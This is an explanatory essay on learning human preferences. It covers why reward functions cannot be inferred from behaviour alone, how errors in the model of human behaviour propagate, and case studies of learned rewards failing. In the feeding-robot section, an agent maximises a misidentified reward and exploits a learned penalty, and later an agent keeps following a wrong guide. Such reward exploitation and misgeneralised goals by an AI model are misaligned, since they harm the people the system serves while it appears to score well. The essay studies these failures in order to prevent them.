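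The last step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to get the size of every such effect right. People also disagree about what is rational. They gave different answers about what a rational person would do in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the sensible pair depends on who is judging, specifying one takes information about the judge as well as the demonstrator.

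This conjecture could be false. The shortest program for a person's policy might store what the person wants and then apply their biases, since that is roughly how the behaviour came about. The sensible pair would then be among the shortest, but a programmer could still wrap that program in the greedy planner's loop, or reverse both signs, with very little extra code. So the first four steps hold without the fifth, and favouring simplicity would at best leave the sensible pair nearly tied with these alternatives.

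How close depends on the programming language. In a rigged language, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible pair, and every other pair could take millions of characters. Switching languages changes the length of a program by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations the argument uses add at most a small amount, c, to a program's length. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem, and they leave the size of c to intuition.

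Even a small c matters, because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. Those odds would help if they favoured the sensible pair over its opposite, but we can't tell from the argument which one they favour. A language with built-in terms for temptation and regret would probably favour the sensible pair, but whoever chose that language would have assumed the answer in advance.

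Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes all three contrived pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

### Why more environments do not help

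One trip in the second town shifted the odds between the courier's two possible preferences by a factor of seven because the agent used the same formula, Boltzmann rationality, to predict what a courier with each preference would do there. An agent that does not know the planner loses that advantage. If it treats the town as part of the state, the courier's behaviour in a hundred towns is one longer policy, and the greedy planner fits that policy too, with a reward of 1 for whatever the courier did in each town.

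Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

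An observer could settle the matter by looking at how Alice reached the decision, if they could tell which part of her reasoning was about cards and which was about Bob. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards could also settle it, but this assumes that she would act sensibly on what she knew, which is an assumption about her planner.

People constantly make such judgements about each other, and often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity do not determine the answer, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and connect them to David Hume's claim that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. One example is treating the dieter's remorse after lunch as evidence of what the dieter wants. An agent without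 that assumption would record the remorse as just another behaviour.

### If something is already known about human planning

All of this applies to an agent that starts out knowing nothing about how people plan, which is not the position that engineers are in. Suppose that psychologists have established that the dieter gives future consequences half the weight they should have. The canteen also takes orders a week ahead, and on the order form the dieter turns down cake nine times out of ten. Write b for the pleasure of a slice and h for the harm to the dieter's health. At the counter the pleasure is immediate and the harm is in the future. On the order form both are in the future. So:

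at the counter: b − 0.5·h = 2.2

a week ahead: 0.5·(b − h) = −2.2

The solution is b = 8.8 and h = 13.2, so each slice makes the dieter 4.4 points worse off, and the agent should leave cake off the shopping list. A model with no bias cannot fit both sets of choices, because cake would have to be worth 2.2 at the counter and −2.2 on the form.

So a second kind of situation helps once the agent knows what type of bias the demonstrator has. But that knowledge is partly a judgement, because the same choices fit someone who really does value cake at 2.2 and fills in the form to look disciplined. An experiment can show that people choose differently a week ahead, but not that the choice at the counter is the mistaken one. Most people would accept that it is, and an agent that assumes so will usually do better than one that assumes nothing. The theorem allows for such an agent, but it implies that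 somebody has to choose the assumption and cannot check it against data about behaviour.

Steinhardt and Evans use an example in their essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning to show how much one such assumption can change the inferred preferences. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing gives her a reward of R, doing the work subtracts 1, and each day of delay subtracts a tiny amount more. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day.

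Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on her nine choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, so an assistant that relied on it might have cancelled the task then. When she finished the task on the ninth day, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of R returned to about where it had started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give extra weight to what is immediate, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

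An engineer could try to learn the bias from data instead of writing it in by hand. Rohin Shah and colleagues attempted this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an earlier version of the work, describe two assumptions behind it. One is that the planner is close to Boltzmann-rational, so the program starts there and adjusts the planner to fit what the person does. The other is that the program can learn the planner by supervised training, which requires some tasks where the reward is already known. Behaviour alone is not enough to separate the planner from the reward, and either assumption provides the missing information. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan report in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without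 prior knowledge is difficult.

Hong and colleagues cite Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that an agent that knows what kind of irrationality a demonstrator has can sometimes infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational demonstrator. For example, the agent could infer from the dieter's two patterns of choice how much more they value health than cake, whereas it could infer only that health matters more to someone who never ate cake.

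### Mistakes about what the person knew

Bias is only one thing a behavioural model can get wrong. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an agent may also be mistaken about what a person knew, what they could do or what they were working towards.

In one example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes people know all the relevant facts can't explain the walk as a mistake, so it may infer that the person likes going for walks. In another, someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, and a program tracking their keystrokes infers that they want to reset it. If a model includes an option that the person did not really have, it may infer that the person strongly dislikes that option.

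Long-term plans cause a different difficulty. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could in principle be right every time, but small errors in how it represents the plan could easily bring it below 99%. The more accurate model would then be the one that is wrong about what the person wants. An agent using that model would provide more boring work even if it could reach the goal directly.

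### How wrong the model may be

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much error an agent can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study an agent that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong rule for how a person's behaviour follows from their reward function. The agent finds a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly under the assumed rule, and Skalse and Abate compare that function with the true one using two standards.

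The stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. Under this standard, an agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about the temperature, 1/β, because that error only multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number. Any other error in the behavioural model changes the ranking for at least some reward functions.

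The looser standard requires only that the two reward functions have the same best policies. Under this standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever pattern the other choices follow. This covers much ordinary carelessness, but not the dieter, whose most frequent choice at the counter is the wrong one. The older assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no errors under either standard.

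Neither standard allows for a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Wrong dynamics include cases where the agent understands the world correctly and the person does not. Suppose a gambler can win 1,005 or lose 995 on a bet, and believes the odds are even. The bet then seems to be worth 5 on average, so the gambler usually takes it. But the true chance of losing is 51%, so the bet loses 15 on average. An agent that knows the true odds, and assumes the gambler does too, will infer that the gambler wants to bet and will keep placing these losing bets.

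*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the pass-or-fail comparison with the 0-to-1 distance from the same authors' work on changed environments. Reward functions with opposite rankings are 1 apart, and almost unrelated ones are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed value of the agent's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true of any error in the assumed dynamics. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an engineer has little hope of getting the discount factor exactly right.

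Modelling the person's psychology more realistically would not remove the problem. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate show that the result about dynamics covers every behavioural model in which a person's choices depend on the reward function only through the values of the best available plans. That includes models with elaborate patterns of error. They leave open whether hyperbolic discounting leads to a similar result about discount rates.

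### A more hopeful result

Hong and colleagues asked whether a better model of a person's behaviour leads to a better estimate of their reward function. They assume the reward function has a known form with unknown parameters θ, such as how much reaching a goal is worth. The agent chooses the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely under its model of the person. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ, and the error in the model as its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

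Their first theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator whose difference from the model is arbitrarily small but who misleads the agent so badly that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible.

The proof constructs an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer low numbers or high ones. The agent sees one choice, 1, and infers a preference for high numbers. In fact, the person prefers low numbers but vastly overrates a tiny range around 1. This range can be as narrow as you like, so the person's policy is almost identical to the model's. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the person has to overrate exactly the actions that the agent happened to observe.

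Their second theorem excludes quirks like this one by assuming that both the real policy and the assumed one are strongly log-concave in θ. In other words, if you plot the logarithm of the probability of any action against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less attractive as θ rises, it cannot become more attractive again. They also assume that only one value of θ fits the data best. Then, on average over the demonstrations that the agent might see:

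squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real policy and the assumed one

Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward. The model's error is averaged over only the states that the person visits, so the model can be badly wrong about situations that never arise.

Log-concavity is natural for simple preferences. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not make them switch to vanilla. But it fails in some ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up might have a very low θ or a very high one, and a small error in the model could change the estimate from one to the other.

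Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular mistakes. If the person has false beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most 2·A·R / (1 − γ)² times the size of the error in those beliefs, where A is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount factor. This bound is weak, so any reassurance has to come from the experiments. In their gridworld, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 750, before multiplying by 2/c. The squared error of the inferred θ could never be more than 9, because θ had to lie between 1 and 4.

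In the gridworld, the demonstrator could go past lava to a distant goal worth θ or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. As their policies moved away from the agent's model of them, the error in the agent's estimate of θ grew, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, θ was the pad's position, and the simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play.

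Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. Starting with a model of a near-perfect player, they mixed in more and more of the human policy. As the model came closer to the human policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a very large one in the inferred reward.

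This is encouraging evidence about gradual improvement, but the test was fairly easy. Each experiment inferred a single number. The mixed models also improved by moving straight towards the human policy, which the experimenters had already trained a program to imitate. A psychologist trying to improve a model of dieters has no such target, and could correct one bias while introducing another.

### Why both sets of theorems hold

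Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to errors in the behavioural model, while Hong and colleagues conclude that better models give better inferred rewards. The theorems are compatible because they concern different quantities.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Any, unless someone restricts them | A known form with a few unknown numbers and one best fit |
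| Error in the reward | Difference in how policies rank | Squared distance between the numbers |
| What the theorem covers | The worst reward function | The average over possible demonstrations |

The choice of measure has a large effect on how accurate an inference appears. Suppose the only unknown is how much more someone likes tea than coffee. If the true value is 0.01 and the agent infers −0.01, the squared error is 0.0004, which is an excellent result by Hong and colleagues' measure. It is the worst possible result by Skalse and Abate's measure, because the ranking is reversed. If the true value is 5 and the agent infers 50, the squared error is 2,025, but the ranking is perfect.

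Skalse and Abate argue that ranking is what matters, since an agent that plans with the inferred reward acts on the ranking. Their distance comes with a bound on regret, but the bound is relative. It compares the loss with the most that the person could lose in that environment, so an agent that serves coffee to someone who prefers tea counts as a complete failure, even if the person loses only 0.01 points. Squared distance is a poor guide to what an agent will do, but a relative measure can greatly exaggerate a trivial mistake.

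The range of possible reward functions matters more. Skalse and Abate's proofs here, like their proofs about changed environments, rely on reward functions in which very large amounts cancel out, such as the gambler's 1,005 and −995. If the stakes were 1 and −0.99, the same false belief about the odds would cost the gambler almost nothing. In Lunar Lander, only the position of the pad was unknown, so no such reward function was available. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is a worst case and that restricting the reward functions can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if only a single transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. But a false restriction can exclude the right reward function, as when a model includes only pleasure and health but the dieter takes cake mainly to be sociable.

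For an engineer, then, the useful question is how much an error in the model matters for the choices that the agent will face. Suppose that pleasure and health really are all that matter to the dieter, and that the only uncertain thing is how much weight the dieter gives to future consequences. The true weight is 0.5. For each weight that the agent might assume, the two equations from the canteen give a different pleasure and harm:

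| Assumed weight | Pleasure of a slice | Harm of a slice | Net value of an ordinary slice | Net value of a slice with a fifth less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 8.8 | 13.2 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| 0.6 | 11.0 | 14.7 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.9 | 44.0 | 46.4 | −2.4 | +6.8 |

All three rows perfectly fit the dieter's choices at the counter and on the order form, and correctly imply that the dieter is better off without ordinary cake. An agent that assumes 0.6 instead of 0.5 gets slightly different numbers but makes the same decisions. An agent that assumes 0.9 infers a huge pleasure and a huge harm that almost cancel out. When the shop starts selling a slightly healthier cake, this agent buys it every week, and each slice leaves the dieter 1.8 points worse off. If someone had first offered the dieter the healthier cake on the order form, the dieter would usually have turned it down, which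 would have revealed the agent's error.

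## The feeding robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head

An inferred reward function can fail even if the environment stays the same and nobody makes a mistake in showing what they want. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot learned a reward function for feeding a patient from comparisons between pairs of attempts. The function gave the better attempt a higher score in 97.6% of new pairs. But when the robot maximised that function, it moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head.

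Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, in which a learned reward function predicts held-out data well but leads to bad behaviour when an agent maximises it. It often results from causal confusion, where the learner relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good.

### Three robots that passed the test

The main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food to a patient's mouth on a spoon. In Itch Scratching, a robot must scratch a particular spot on a person's arm. Each task came with a known true reward function, so the experimenters could measure how good the resulting behaviour was.

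1. They trained a policy on the true reward function, then spoiled it to varying degrees by replacing some of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 attempts, ranging from expert to completely random.
2. A program compared every possible pair of attempts, 52,326 in all, and marked the one with the higher true reward as better.
3. A neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model.
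4. A new policy learned by reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward function.

The test set consisted of 1,770 comparisons between 60 other attempts, produced in the same way.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

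The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The scratching robot waved the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. More comparisons made a large difference only in Feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326.

Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they exhibit the problem, so the results don't show how common it is. They also tested HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its speed. The reward function learned for HalfCheetah was misleading with the smallest dataset but roughly right with the larger ones.

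### How the spoon ended up behind the head

Suppose only the spoon's distance from the mouth matters. The true reward is then minus that distance. The learned reward function behaved more like a signed position, which is negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it.

| Position of spoon | True reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (signed position) |
|---|---|---|
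| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where the two columns agree. The test attempts came from the same source, so the columns rarely differed there either. But the optimisation drove the robot to the highest signed position, which is as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

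The real network was more complicated than this table. To see what it had learned, Tien and colleagues measured how much its output changed when each input changed slightly. The learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate as the spoon moved past the mouth, whereas a correct reward would have started to fall.

The spoon's position relative to the mouth matters to the patient. The network learned the wrong function of this relevant input, so removing irrelevant inputs wouldn't have solved the problem. Distinguishing the right function from the wrong one required more attempts in the training data in which the spoon went too far.

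### Ruling out the optimiser

A robot can also fail because reinforcement learning didn't find a good policy for a good reward function. In that case, the learned reward function would give a higher score to the policy trained on the true reward than to the robot's own policy. In Feeding, it gave the robot's own policy 277 and the policy trained on the true reward 124, while the true reward function gave them −27 and 129. The same reversal occurred in Reacher and Itch Scratching, so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures.

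This check gave the opposite result on HalfCheetah. With the largest dataset, the learned reward function scored the robot's own policy at 191 and the better policy at 816. The robot still ran badly, but this time the main fault was in the optimisation.

### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels and hidden food

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received the angles and speeds of the joints. In the data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning increased the speed so much that even this small weight produced a very high score. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs the experimenters removed.

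Wrong labels made misidentification worse. Tien and colleagues simulated people who chose with Boltzmann-rational noise, gave too little weight to the early part of an attempt, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or picked the wrong attempt 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the robots performed much worse. The Boltzmann-rational people mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In these experiments, some reward functions with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others that had learned from less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

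In another version of Feeding, the network couldn't observe what happened to the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden, since the true reward still penalised spills during training. So the robot needed to see the food only to learn from comparisons that food mattered.

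The 97% in this experiment is much better than the 60% in the main one, which suggests that the outcome in Feeding is sensitive to details of training. For example, larger reward networks steadily improved performance in Feeding with the largest dataset, but not in the other cases the experimenters tried.

Itch Scratching was harder to fix. A scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move far enough between touches and not press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but it still failed with perfect labels, more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved much more once the network received an extra input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

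### Why low test error does not bound regret

Suppose 0.1% of the spoon positions in the data are 20 cm behind the mouth, and the learned reward is 40 points too high at those positions and exactly right everywhere else. If each comparison is between two positions, the learned reward can get at most 0.2% of comparisons wrong, so test accuracy is at least 99.8%. But a robot that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon to one of the positions behind the mouth and leaves it there.

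A standard inequality relates the error on the data to the error that the robot encounters:

average error where the policy goes ≤ √(C × mean squared error on the data)

C measures how far the policy strays from the data. It is the ratio of how often the policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data, averaged over the situations the policy visits. Here C is 1,000 and the mean squared error is 0.001 × 40², or 1.6, so the bound is 40, which equals the error behind the head. If the policy visited each position as often as it appears in the data, C would be 1 and the bound about 1.3.

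*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound with the same two ingredients for language models trained on human feedback. It assumes that the policy never enters a situation with zero probability in the training data. If the policy does, C is infinite and there is no bound.

A low enough error would still guarantee low regret wherever C is finite. If C is 1,000, the mean squared error would have to be below 0.001 to keep the error behind the head below 1 point. But C depends on a policy that doesn't exist until someone optimises the reward function, so a test on held-out comparisons can't show how low the error has to be.

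Tien and colleagues measured this gap with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the situations that came up during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). An engineer who used the training data to choose between them would have picked the larger network, even though it was less accurate during reinforcement learning.

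Tien and colleagues tried to keep the robot from straying beyond the data by training a classifier to recognise unfamiliar situations and penalising the robot based on the classifier's output. Performance got even worse, apparently because the penalty was another learned function that the robot could exploit.

### The driver that brakes because the brake light is on

Researchers had already found causal confusion in agents that copy actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two identical networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the person's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. Once it is driving, the light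 comes on only if it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking when a pedestrian steps out.

The symptom is that extra information makes an agent better at prediction but worse at the task. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) in a realistic driving game. A network that saw the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

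Their remedy is to find out which inputs the expert's actions really depend on. They train a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gives one policy for each hypothesis about what matters. They then choose between the hypotheses in one of two ways:

- They run some of the policies, find the situations in which the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.
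- They run the policies and compare the total reward that each one earns.

On two simple control tasks, running the policies identified the right inputs after tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked, and it took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks an expert about situations the learner has reached. On Atari games, running the policies helped but asking the expert didn't. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the game score.

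Running the policies would not help the feeding robot. That method requires a true score for each attempt, and the robot is learning from comparisons because no such score is available. The method also requires a separate input for each fact about the world. The brake light is an input that someone can hide, but the feeding robot needs the spoon's position.

### Causal confusion in the robot models of 2026

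Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from far more data than the 2019 driver, but they still have this problem.

*PerturBot* (2026) describes robots that may lift an arm even when the gripper has closed on nothing, because lifting followed closing in the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing such shortcuts. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots skipped the burger they should have packed first and went straight to the fries, because they used the remaining objects to track their progress through the task.

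Correcting one shortcut may not correct another. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that models follow familiar scenes instead of the instruction, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes a training method that gives the instruction more influence. That method may not correct the opposite fault, examined in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), in which a familiar instruction overrides what the camera shows after someone has moved the target.

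Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They keep a large robot model fixed and train a small network to correct it, using moments when a human operator takes over. The correction to be learned is the operator's action minus the model's action. It seems natural to give the small network the model's action as an input, but then

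correction − (operator's action − model's action) = (model's action + correction) − operator's action

The left side is the error in learning the correction, and the right side is the error in copying the operator from scratch. The small network can cancel out the model's action, so it has to learn the whole task instead of a small adjustment. More data doesn't change this, because the two problems are mathematically the same.

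In a simulated task that involved sticking a soft pad onto a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received the model's action as an input lowered the success rate to 40%. When the correction network didn't receive that action, the success rate rose to 95%. As with the covered dashboard, removing one input fixed the problem, but someone had to know which input to remove.

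### Better data

Causal confusion often goes away if the misleading correlation is removed from the data. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. In the demonstrations, a white background usually went with pulling horizontally. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, and the top book fell. The researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the dataset, which raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 84%.

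The usual kind of feedback sometimes can't break the correlation. If a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop that has a cup beside it, the arm moves away from both. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's motion unchanged and let the person move the laptop instead, so that only the laptop can explain the correction. None of the models they tested could identify the laptop from corrections to the arm. One of them learned a close match to the true preference from edits to the scene, while others learned to avoid too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would make useful ones.

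Both remedies require someone to suspect a particular confusion. A more automatic approach is to let the robot optimise its reward function, collect comparisons of the resulting behaviour, and repeat. This should produce data in the situations where the reward function is wrong. Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds, adding ten attempts from the latest policy each time. Test error remained very low, but the robot still performed badly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, so it doesn't show that active queries fail in general. Villin and colleagues had more success with their choice of mazes, but their learner knew in advance which features the reward depended on.

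### Rewards that fit every demonstrator

Another approach looks for a reward function that explains several demonstrators equally well. If one demonstrator likes to stay close to the left wall and another to the right, a preference for either wall will fit only one of them, but their shared goal will fit both. The method in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) keeps each source of demonstrations separate and penalises a reward function if scaling it slightly up or down would make it fit one of the sources better.

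They tested this on simulated walking and running robots by learning a reward function from ten demonstrations, changing the robot's body mass, and training a new policy from scratch. The table gives the true reward the new policy earned when they learned the reward function with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Fu and colleagues. The smoothness penalty is a common technique that has nothing to do with causes.

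| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty was best or nearly best for every robot, but for three of the five, smoothness alone provided most of the improvement. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot by picking the values that performed best, which an engineer without the true reward function couldn't do.

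The method also needs demonstrators who bring the spoon from different directions. If they all bring it from the front, signed position fits all of them equally well and the penalty has no effect.

### Using language to say what matters

People can often say why they prefer one attempt to another. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained robots to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the colours were swapped for the test. Their method uses a language model to turn a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the network represents attempts. It then trains the network to explain each preference only by differences along that direction.

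In a picking task with camera images, a reward function learned from comparisons alone was right about only 17% of pairs after the swap, so it had mostly learned colour. With reasons, accuracy rose to 71%. In a version without images, increasing comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that didn't use reasons in this way. Adding reasons to a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on picking from 54% to 78%. Hwang and colleagues worked only in simulation, and a program generated the reasons from the true reward, whereas real people's reasons may be vague or wrong.

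*GIFT*, the system from the coffee cup example, uses a language model to work out the reason. The language model compares what a person did with other behaviour in the same scene and summarises the person's intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, the language model determines whether the object matters for that intent and, if so, which object from training it corresponds to. The robot then applies its old reward function as if the new object were the familiar one. For example, it can treat modelling clay like the paintbrush it saw in training, while ignoring a toothbrush that only looks similar or has a similar name.

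Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often each method identified the attempt the person would prefer. *GIFT* beat the next best method by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. It also favoured the right objects in the two tasks they tried on a real robot arm. But it relied on accurate written descriptions of the objects, and it could not abstain when the language model's guess about the intent was uncertain.

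Neither method directly addresses the feeding robot's mistake. A reason such as "the spoon is closer to the mouth" shows the network which feature matters, but if the spoon always comes from the front in the data, signed position still fits that reason perfectly. *GIFT* replaces unfamiliar objects with familiar ones and leaves all positions unchanged, so a robot that had learned to maximise signed position would still move the spoon behind the patient's head.

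## An agent that keeps following its guide when the guide is wrong

The feeding robot failed because it had learned a faulty reward function, but an agent can also fail after being trained with a correct one. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind described an agent that had learned to earn points by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always made mistakes, the agent kept following and lost points, even though it could observe the losses.

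The agent came from research on cultural transmission, the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield, Collister and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn a route by watching someone and remember it after that person left.

### How the agent learned to follow

The agent moves around a simulated landscape that contains obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular cycle, in either direction. The cycle changes every episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct sphere after that. If it enters a wrong sphere, it loses 1 point and has to start the cycle again from there. With n spheres, a random guess at the cycle is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which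 is one in three for four spheres and one in 60 for six.

During training, an expert programmed with the cycle moved around the same landscape. The agent received reward only for its own visits to spheres, not for imitation, although an extra training signal encouraged it to track the expert's position. The expert disappeared at random moments, so the agent did better if it remembered the route.

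In 1,000 trials in which the expert showed one of the two correct directions, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the expert's direction. The agent could also learn from recordings of a human player.

In an early experiment with small, easy worlds, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to find the cycle by trial and error without help. Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted an agent that learned from others, so in later experiments they made the worlds harder as the agent improved, and it never reached the independent stage. This training made the agent an excellent follower but left it little reason to learn what to do without a good guide.

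### What it did with a bad guide

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already tried guides that were wrong for only part of an episode. The table shows what the agent did in each case. The scores are calculated from the rules for an agent that visits 20 spheres and copies its guide perfectly, assuming that every sphere on the wrong route except the first of the episode is a mistake.

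| Guide | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | Followed | 20 |
| Right for 10 spheres, then absent | Carried on round the right cycle | 20 |
| Right for 10 spheres, then wrong | Followed the guide to the wrong spheres | 0 |
| Wrong for 10 spheres, then absent | Repeated the wrong route alone | −18 |
| Wrong throughout | Followed | −18 |

An agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1. In the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent does about as well as its guide when the guide is an expert, and far worse than a random policy when the guide is an anti-expert.

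The agent received its own rewards as an input, so it could in principle have noticed the first penalty, stopped following and tried a different order. But training had already ended, so the penalties could no longer change the network. They could affect the agent's behaviour only if it had learned during training to distrust its guide after a penalty. It had little chance to learn this, because the experts it trained with were nearly perfect.

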